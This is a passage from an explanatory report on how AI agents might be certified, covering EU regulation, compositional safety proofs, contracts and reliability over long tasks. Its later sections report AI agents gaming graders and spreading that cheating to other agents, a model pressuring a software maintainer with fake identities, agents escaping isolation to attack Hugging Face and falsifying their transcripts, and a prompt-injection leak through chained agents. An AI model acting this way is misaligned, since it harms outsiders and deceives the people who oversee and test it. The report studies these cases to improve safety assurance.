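The more important change was a delay to the high-risk rules. The European Union moved the start date for the areas in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The reasons stated in the regulation are that standards were late and national authorities were appointed late.

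Standards matter because the Act's requirements are vague. Without them, a provider has to decide for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is and hope that an authority later agrees. In some sectors, makers of regulated products may assess themselves only if they follow harmonised standards, so if a standard is missing, they may have to hire a notified body. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 the draft standard on risk management alone had more than 400 pending requests for reconsideration. The standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of the year.

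Nannini and colleagues expect that even the finished standards will not cover agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up between sessions, or tools that an agent discovers for itself. A provider could therefore follow every standard and still have no agreed method for managing the risks most particular to agents.

The delay also means that if a company puts a credit-deciding agent into service before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once the agent's design changes significantly. A recital extends this exemption to later copies of the same model. The exemption is reasonable for machines already built, but for software it may give companies a reason to put off redesigns, including ones that would make an agent safer. The amendments do not specify whether growth in an agent's memory counts as a design change.

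They do mention agents once, in a list of technologies that notified bodies can apply to assess. The list includes "agentic AI" under other emerging technologies but doesn't define it. Since most high-risk systems don't need a notified body, these bodies are likely to assess few agents.

### A camera that stops a machine

Product law looks more workable when the AI does one job inside a machine. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) examines how a manufacturer could certify an AI safety component for industrial machinery. ("Homologation" means official approval.) One of its examples is a system that detects people, which a factory might use to stop a robot arm when someone comes too close.

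The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a notified body to assess safety components that use machine learning in this way. The body can examine a sample of the design and leave the manufacturer to vouch for production, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine a single machine.

The person detector still has no complete specification, because nobody can write down every arrangement of pixels that shows a human. Locherer and colleagues therefore propose a safety case, with measurable claims and indicators that track whether those claims continue to hold in use. For the detector, an indicator might trigger an alarm after five missed detections in a row.

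Suppose the safety case assumes that the detector misses a person in one frame out of 20, and that the misses are independent. The chance that it misses five given frames in a row is then

0.05⁵ ≈ 1 in 3.2 million

If this happens in the first week, one of the assumptions is probably wrong. Perhaps the camera can't distinguish dark overalls from a dark floor, so one miss makes the next more likely. The engineers then have something specific to investigate. The indicator does need another way to detect that a person was there, such as a second sensor.

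This is much easier in a factory than it would be for a general assistant. The detector has one purpose, the manufacturer can specify the lighting and distance, and stopping the arm is usually safe. A false alarm interrupts production for only a few minutes. Even so, Locherer and colleagues report that notified bodies have not yet accepted any concrete, systematic method for assessing such components, and that there may be too few notified bodies to do the work.

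They also assumed that machinery makers would follow the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together. The European Union has since moved most AI requirements for machines into machinery law, where the Commission must write equivalent rules that apply by August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards once those are ready.

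## A proof that safe components can form an unsafe system

Regulators approve the finished car as well as its parts largely because of experience. There is also a mathematical reason to do the same with AI agents. Spera (2026) proved in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents that can do no harm separately may be able to do harm together. The proof takes only a few lines, but it is harder to determine when it applies.

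### Capabilities, rules and closure

In Spera's model, a capability is something a system can do, such as look up an order or send an email. A rule makes another capability available only when the system has all the capabilities listed as the rule's preconditions. The closure of a set of capabilities is the original set plus everything added by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears.

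The designer also lists some forbidden results. A set of capabilities counts as safe if its closure contains none of them.

The smallest counterexample has three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and a single rule:

*u*₁ and *u*₂ → *f*

The rule for *f* needs both *u*₁ and *u*₂, so an agent with only one of them can't reach *f*. The closure of the two together is {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, so the combination is unsafe.

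For example, suppose one agent can read confidential files but can't contact anyone outside the company, and another can email outsiders but can't read the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but together they can if the first can pass text to the second.

The failure requires a rule with at least two preconditions. If every rule had just one, anything the pair could reach would follow from a single starting capability through a chain of rules. The agent with that capability could reach the same result alone, so testing the agents separately would be enough.

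Testing pairs may not be enough either. Suppose the invoice agent can read email from outsiders (*r*), change the bank details in a supplier's record (*w*) and pay the account on record (*p*). Two rules apply:

*r* and *w* → *c*, an outsider can change a supplier's account number

*c* and *p* → *f*, an outsider can collect a supplier's payment

When the system starts with all three capabilities, the first pass adds *c* and the second adds *f*. If any one of the three is missing, *f* cannot be reached. An examiner who checked every tool and every pair of tools would therefore find nothing wrong.

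Spera acknowledges that this is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians have long known that rules with several preconditions behave this way, and security engineers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions. He claims only to have put the point into a precise form that suits AI agents. A provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so he may profit if companies adopt them.

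### How often it matters

The theorem shows that safe components can form an unsafe system, not that they usually do. Spera examined 900 trajectories (records of multi-tool tasks) from two public benchmarks and found joint preconditions in 42.6% of them (95% interval 39.4% to 45.8%). A baseline planner went ahead without all the preconditions in 38.2% of the relevant cases. Spera's own planner never did, but this was guaranteed because it fires a rule only when every precondition is present.

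It isn't clear what the 38.2% is a percentage of. Spera describes a subset of 280 trajectories from one benchmark, but his other figures imply that only about 237 of that benchmark's trajectories had joint preconditions. He plans to repeat the study on two more benchmarks.

More importantly, a planning error is not in itself a harm. In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, finding the best price requires the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search. A planner that looks for the best price before the hotel search has finished may get an error message or a poor price, but nobody is hurt. The benchmark figures show that the kind of rule the theorem needs is common, which is some reason to take the theorem seriously. But they don't count forbidden results, so they don't show how many of those rules have dangerous results.

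*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring danger. The researchers collected 1,520 "skills", add-ons for AI coding assistants, from a public registry. Of these, 651 passed a check for risky combinations of abilities within a single skill. The researchers then ran a scanner on all 211,575 pairs of those 651 skills. It flagged 22% of them, most often because one skill could read files and the other could send data over the network.

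Most of these were false alarms. After a human audit of 200 flagged cases, the researchers estimated that about 18% were real risks, which would be roughly 4% of all pairs. For the combination of file reading and network access, only 2 of the 20 audited cases were real risks.

A model may also decline to use a dangerous combination. When asked directly to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands in all nine trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. In a separate control with six other models, compliance was highest when no skills were installed. Closure can show which harms are possible, but estimating how likely they are requires testing the model.

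### Checking the whole set at once

The theorem has a useful converse. If the rules are known and fixed, a program can compute the closure of the whole system and see whether it contains anything forbidden. The work grows in proportion to

*n* + *mk*

where *n* is the number of capabilities, *m* the number of rules and *k* the largest number of preconditions in any rule. With 1,000 capabilities, 5,000 rules and at most four preconditions, that is about 21,000 elementary steps, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

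If a set of tools passes the check, every smaller set drawn from it also passes, because removing a capability can't make a new rule fire. A company with 20 tools can therefore check all 20 together instead of checking each of the 1,140 groups of three.

The company can test a safeguard in the same way before building it. Suppose a change to a supplier's record now needs approval from staff, *s*:

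*r* and *w* and *s* → *c*

The agent doesn't have *s*, so its closure is {*r*, *w*, *p*}, which doesn't include the forbidden payment. The calculation assumes that a fraudster can't get the approval. If staff approve everything the agent submits, *s* is always present and the safeguard has no effect.

Checking a known change also takes little computation. In a follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) showed that computing closure is equivalent to answering queries in a simple form of Datalog, a database language. Existing methods for updating query results can therefore recheck only what a change affects.

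The check is fast because the model leaves out amounts, probabilities and deadlines, and assumes that a capability, once gained, is never lost. Richer questions can be far harder to answer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) points out that when agents remember everything but can't see each other's internal state, no algorithm can answer every question about what a group of them could force to happen.

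### When nobody knows all the rules

The result of a closure check depends on how complete its list of rules is. Adding a rule can enlarge the closure but never shrink it, so newly discovered rules can overturn a finding that a system is safe, but not a finding that it is unsafe.

New rules are likely to turn up when the system includes a language model. An analyst might list email as the only way for a confidential file to leave the company, but an agent with a calendar tool could paste the text into an invitation to an outsider, and an agent with a browser could put it in a web address. If the agent can write and run code, each program it writes may add a capability that nobody listed.

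Spera considers how to learn the rules from records of past tasks an open problem. Such records would help, but they include only combinations that somebody has already tried, and an attacker will look for others.

Software engineers call a version of this problem feature interaction, in which features that work separately can conflict when installed together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's harness, the software that surrounds its model. It finds that researchers have mostly looked within one kind of component and overlooked interactions between different kinds as they change. For instance, a new memory feature may be harmless until someone adds a new tool.

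Even when a policy is known, it is hard to turn into formal rules. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Current models probably do better, but if a rule is wrong, even a flawless check against it gives false confidence.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

Spera writes that validating components individually and then combining them gives no formal guarantee that the resulting system is safe. Engineers can reasonably reply that evidence about a component carries over if the rest of the system meets the assumptions behind that evidence. Chip makers already rely on this reasoning when they list their assumptions for car makers.

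An assume-guarantee contract makes those assumptions explicit. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The agent guarantees to stay within the authorised limit, assuming that another service supplies valid information about what is authorised.

For two components, where the second relies on the first, the rule is:

1. If assumption *A*₁ holds, component 1 delivers guarantee *G*₁.
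2. If assumption *A*₂ holds, component 2 delivers guarantee *G*₂.
3. The surroundings, *E*, ensure *A*₁.
4. *E* and *G*₁ together ensure *A*₂.
5. *G*₁ and *G*₂ together imply *S*, the safety requirement for the system.

Therefore *S* holds whenever *E* does. Each component's maker can establish its own line, 1 or 2, separately, but the company that combines the components has to establish the other three. If two components rely on each other, the argument also needs a starting point, which usually comes from showing that each component meets its guarantee at the next step if both have met theirs so far.

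This doesn't contradict Spera's theorem. The evidence that the file-reading agent was safe depended on its output staying inside the company, and the evidence for the email agent depended on nobody handing it confidential text. Connecting the two agents violates both conditions. Written contracts would have exposed the problem before anyone connected the agents.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. CaMeL is a defence that plans an agent's actions using only trusted instructions, so that text from a tool can't add new actions to the plan. It assumes that those instructions can be trusted. The researchers used CaMeL to protect three agents, one querying a database, one sending messages and one coordinating the other two. They asked the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The summary included a hostile line from the database,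 and the coordinator pasted it all into its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent treated the line as a command and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

The proposed remedy enforces the assumption by sending instructions and data through separate channels. In tests on five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had it separately, and none with the new protocol. Protecting each agent separately produced almost all of the reduction, which supports testing components. But every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents crossed a boundary between them, and attackers who know about that weakness will target it.

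A guarantee can also hold for each component but not for the whole system. Two payment programs might each guarantee to pay an order only once, yet a company that runs both could pay it twice. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) therefore requires a check that combining tools adds no effects beyond those their separate guarantees cover.

### Contracts for the invoice agent

Suppose the company's requirement, *S*, is that money goes only to suppliers it has ordered from, and never more than the order was for. The contracts might look like this:

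| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Nothing in an invoice works as an instruction. | It requests payment only for genuine orders. |
| Supplier record | Staff phone the supplier before entering a new account number, and nobody else can edit the record. | Every account belongs to the named supplier. |
| Payment program | The orders are genuine and the supplier record is correct. | It pays each order once, up to the ordered amount, to the account on record. |

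The model's assumption is the hard one to guarantee, because strangers write the invoices. If the payment program simply followed the model's output, the argument for *S* would depend on an assumption that is false whenever a fraudster sends an invoice.

The company can avoid this by leaving the model out of the argument. If staff place the orders and follow the phone rule, then the supplier record is correct and the payment program's assumptions hold, so *S* follows from the program's guarantee. A fraudster might still fool the model into requesting a payment, but the program would reject it.

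This works because an ordinary program can check *S*, but such a program can't check whether a consultant's work was good enough to pay for or whether a reply to a supplier reveals confidential information. For requirements like these, the company still depends on the model, and even with harmless invoices the company could only measure how often the model gets them right.

Contracts can accommodate error rates. If component 1 breaks its guarantee with probability at most *ε*₁, and component 2 with probability at most *ε*₂, then

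chance that the system fails ≤ *ε*₁ + *ε*₂

If the payment program makes an error at most once in 100,000 payments and the supplier record is wrong at most five times in 100,000, the system misdirects at most six payments in 100,000. This limit holds even if the errors are related. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes building agents on contracts of this kind. But the error rates must reflect actual use, including fraudulent invoices.

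### Errors over many steps

Long tasks are a separate problem. Even if an agent's components fit together perfectly, every step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *N* steps succeed with probability *p*ᴺ. At 99.9% reliability per step, the chance that 200 steps all succeed is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has only a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake. To complete all 200 steps 99% of the time, it could make only about one mistake in 20,000 steps.

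These figures improve considerably if the agent can recover from its mistakes. If it catches and corrects nine out of ten before they matter, the effective error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of success over 200 steps rises to 98%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same effect with a model in which an error contaminates the agent's work for a while before causing a failure. With invented error rates, a 25% chance of recovery at each contaminated step raises the agent's chance of completing 100 steps without failure from about 10% to about 60%.

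But an agent can't undo a bank transfer by restoring its own memory, and if the bank's confirmation goes missing, an agent that repeats the payment may pay twice. In one benchmark that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another, giving each request a unique key, so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

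Wang, Wen and colleagues also used an AI model to examine 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake had appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. This suggests that checking could be much better. The study doesn't give a recovery rate, because its sample excluded runs in which the agents recovered and went on to succeed.

Errors are often correlated, which can make an agent more likely to complete a task. As an extreme case, suppose one rare misunderstanding either spoils all 200 steps or spoils none. If it happens in one task out of 1,000, the agent completes 99.9% of its tasks. With independent errors at the same average rate per step, it would complete only 82%.

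Real errors are somewhere in between. In software engineering tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 40.4% of steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps after a correct one. If those rates held throughout, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. At that rate, 37% of 20-step runs would have no errors if errors were independent, compared with about 53% when they cluster this way.

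*Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes instead that correlation makes failure exponentially more likely as tasks get longer. That can't be true in general, since its formula gives probabilities above 1 for long enough tasks. Clustering does harm recovery, because an agent that has made one mistake will probably make more. Some of the clustering may reflect hard tasks, on which an agent struggles throughout. But Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers planted errors in its earlier work, so mistakes probably do cause further mistakes.

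Agents may also become less reliable over a long run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Those agents were much less reliable than the invoice agent, but a smaller decline would still matter. If the invoice agent's per-step reliability were 99.9% for its first 100 steps and 99.5% for the next 100, its chance of completing all 200 without a mistake would be 55%. A test that stopped after 100 steps would not detect the decline.

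*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It also describes how an agent can lose its safety rules during a long task. When the history gets too long, software condenses it and may drop a rule that hasn't come up yet. For example, an agent that has handled only small invoices could lose the instruction to ask the finance manager about anything above $5,000 just before a large one arrives. If the payment program also enforces the limit, the agent still can't make the payment without the manager's approval.

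## Agents tested alone and agents in use: experiments and incidents of 2026

In 2026 several research groups tried to measure how often harmless agents form a harmful system, a rate that Spera's theorem does not give. They gave the same models the same kind of work alone and in groups. In two incidents that year, agents attacked real organisations while researchers were testing the agents' hacking skills.

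### How cheating spreads

The largest study concerned "reward hacking", which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on six commercial models. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test checked for a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as code that detects a particular test and returns the expected answer. An agent that couldn't finish honestly was supposed to stop and explain why. Any agent that passed the faulty test had almost certainly cheated.

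Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions. Software labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether it passed the tests. The share of agents that cheated was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% when it contained a cheating submission labelled "accepted".

Part of the difference between solitary agents and teams came from their instructions. The team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when the sentence was left out. A single-agent test using the instructions the teams actually received would have caught much of the problem.

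Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

Of the last two models, GPT-4.1 was much worse once it saw a cheat, although the first column gave no reason to avoid it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

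Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code cheated anyway; the record still contained a method that passed the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings. After the software had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

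Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and showed every agent the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But a third of the agents worked on a second programming problem and none of them cheated, so the evidence that cheating spreads through large networks comes from a single problem.

The study has other limits. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, supplied 16,129 of the agents, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may not hold elsewhere.

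Still, this could happen with invoices. Suppose a company runs several invoice agents that share a log of past payments. One of them splits an $8,000 invoice into two payments of $4,000 and so avoids asking the finance manager, and the payment program accepts both. The other agents can now see in the log that this works. A test with an empty log would not show whether they'd copy it.

### Problems that fall between tasks

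Agents in a team may also overlook a danger that each would have dealt with alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude agents to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

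No software could meet both goals. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. The researchers compared a single agent's choice with that of a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams built on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, than for the same model working alone, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The drop was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, and the other four models dropped 12 to 17. Doing well alone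 didn't predict that a model would do well in a team, and neither did doing well in a team on a different task.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished software on real data, noticed that the software was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these behaviours.

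Each programmer finished its own part and left the whole to somebody else, which social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that rewrites other people's work creates other risks. The explanation is less certain than the drop itself, because the model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, and on the news task the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

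Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to give one programmer authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. The arrangement resembles the American rule that whoever completes an ambulance must certify the finished vehicle.

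The researchers tested only Claude models. They also treated the single agent's choice as the target, which measures what teamwork changes but doesn't show that the single agent's software was safe enough for a hospital.

### One agent for each user

The sepsis team at least had a common employer. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that act for different people who share something scarce. They compared a single agent serving everyone with a group in which each person had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of their four simulated settings:

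| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar, with facts arriving over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

The fourth setting was a group order or booking in which one person made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent honoured such requests about twice as often.

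Most of these failures arose in the handoff of information between agents, which a test of either agent alone would leave out, rather than from a lack of skill. In 80% of the cases where the clinic's agents failed an urgent patient, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. In the group orders, somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had the message in view at the time in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

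The remedies differed by setting. A team lead helped agents share the computing budget. Letting only a lead place group orders made almost no difference, as 47% of previously failed orders succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without any change. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%. At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the group's result from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

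Most of these are failures of service, and only some would endanger anyone. The researchers built the scenarios to create conflict. Users who work for rival companies may not be able to share a single agent.

Agents can also interfere with one another because they reason alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents chose between a service with room for six jobs and another with room for two. All nine saw the same record of a recent success at the larger service. When all nine chose it, they completed six jobs instead of the possible eight. Each agent's choice was reasonable, but the group would have done better on average if the agents had chosen partly at random.

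### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted.

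In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says several cases came close to causing some.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules, but Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even without that mistake. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

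Agents took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The runs weren't independent trials, because one agent left messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

### Asking a model and watching it

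In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether Mythos 5 attacked because it didn't know that the maintainer was a real person. They replayed the run from just before the attack, editing the summary the model was working from and letting it continue in a simulation without internet access. They also asked the model directly whether attacking would harm a real person.

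The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. After about four, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 30%).

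Five of the six other models in the replays also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this mismatch between what the models said and what they did depends on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the researchers found clear evidence of a mismatch in three models, including Mythos 5.

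All these replays start from one unusual run, so they can't establish how common such attacks are. They do show that a model's answers to questions about right and wrong can be poor evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long, difficult task. A company would learn more about its invoice agent by giving it an urgent invoice with an unverified account and seeing whether it pays than by asking it whether it should.

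### When a model recognises a test

Certifiers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 instead mistakenly treated real people as part of a test. It often gave bad reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, even though human programmers also use such tools.

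Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, was the only one that did not attack in the replays. It also reasoned more often that researchers might be evaluating its behaviour, and models that reason this way generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They left another new model, GPT-6 Astra, out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be trusted.

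A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a model attacks in a fraction *r* of the runs that it takes to be real, never attacks when it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction *q* of tests. The attack rate that testers see is

*r*(1 − *q*)

If a model attacks in 20% of runs (*r*) but recognises 90% of tests (*q*) and doesn't attack in those, testers see attacks in only 2% of runs. A much safer model that attacks in 2% of runs and never recognises a test would get the same score.

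The testers could discard the runs in which the model mentions a test. That would leave ten out of 100 runs, and the chance that the dangerous model attacks in none of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The testers would need many more runs, and the method fails if the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes its surroundings as simulated. This seems right, given an incident in which a model's output described real surroundings as simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has detected that it is being tested.

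### The attack on Hugging Face

Earlier in July, OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by the agents in about five days. The attackers ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

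Many of these agents had received impossible tasks by accident. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way. The agents looked for a general way to fool the automatic scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers but reasoned that the scorer would check how they got them, a check OpenAI had not built.

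Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it, even though agents recognised that it was outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A tester who assumed that each agent would pursue only its own score would not have predicted this.

Anyone estimating the risk in advance would probably have treated the agents as independent. If each had a 1% chance of joining an attack, regardless of what the others did, about 12 of the 1,200 would join, and the chance of 700 joining would be practically zero. That estimate depends on the agents' isolation as much as on the 1%, so an assurance argument needs evidence that the isolation holds when agents try to get around it.

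METR found that the agents had also tampered with the evidence, falsifying actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The cases it found were all small, easily spotted trials, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. In-service monitoring relies on such records, so an agent must not be able to alter them.

### How much METR could establish

Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They agreed on the scope with OpenAI, which set the dates and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR says OpenAI withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report.

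OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, which METR estimates covered more than 90% of what the agents did on the main message board. With that coverage, the findings about how many agents communicated and took part are fairly secure. The findings about motive are less secure, because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long and the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them. The reading agents made mistakes that took some time to discover. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled its researchers.

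The agreed scope excluded several questions that matter for certification: how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that METR could not question. In a proposal reported by The Decoder, METR acknowledges that an investigation that also covered root causes could take weeks or months.

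### The case for testing agents alone

A defender of single-agent testing could reply that the trouble in both incidents began with individual agents. Many of OpenAI's agents were already looking for ways to cheat before they found one another, and Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer without help from other agents. Vaid's study shows that giving one agent an impossible task and watching what it does can reveal cheating, and such a test is easy to run.

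Newer models also did better in some of these tests. Opus 5.5 did not cheat in Vaid's experiments or attack in AISI's replays, though this may be partly because it recognised the test.

Serious incidents appear to be rare, too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration error. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Most of those transcripts came from tests and training, not customers' use. The search also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had picked out, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four cases.

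Testers can prepare the surroundings in which a single agent works. In many of Vaid's experiments, one live agent worked with a record that the experimenter had planted. This is still a component test, but it checks what happens when an assumption about the rest of the system is false. Testers can plant an example of cheating that was accepted, a false message from a colleague or a hostile invoice, and repeat the test hundreds of times.

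Testers can plant only problems they have thought of, and some failures depend on the size of the group. In the shared computing budget experiment, 82% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted when there were four of them, but only 25% did when there were sixteen. The company with the invoice agents could plant a split payment in the log and find out in an afternoon whether one agent copies it, but it would have to run all ten agents to learn whether each would leave a suspicious invoice for another to deal with.

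## A safety case for a company's use of a coding agent

Even if the company tested all ten invoice agents together, someone would still have to work out what the results imply about paying real suppliers. They could set out that reasoning as a safety case, like those the UN rules require for driverless cars.

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil and rail industries followed after their own disasters. Regulators set goals and left operators to show how they would meet them, partly because detailed rules lag behind new technology.

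### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case sets out the claims, arguments and evidence that assurance relies on. The top claim depends on narrower claims, which may depend on still narrower ones, down to claims that evidence supports directly.

For the invoice agent, the top claim might be that money goes only to suppliers the company has ordered from. A narrower claim would be that every account number on record belongs to the right supplier. The evidence could be a log of staff phone calls to each supplier confirming its account number.

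A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Some defeaters suggest that the claim is false, such as a supplier's complaint that its money never arrived. Others undermine the evidence. For example, if staff phoned the number printed on a forged letter, the log is not evidence of who owns the account. People writing a safety case look for defeaters deliberately. They can respond to one by adding evidence, changing the system, weakening the claim, or recording the remaining risk and asking somebody to accept it.

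### A robot maker and its coding agent

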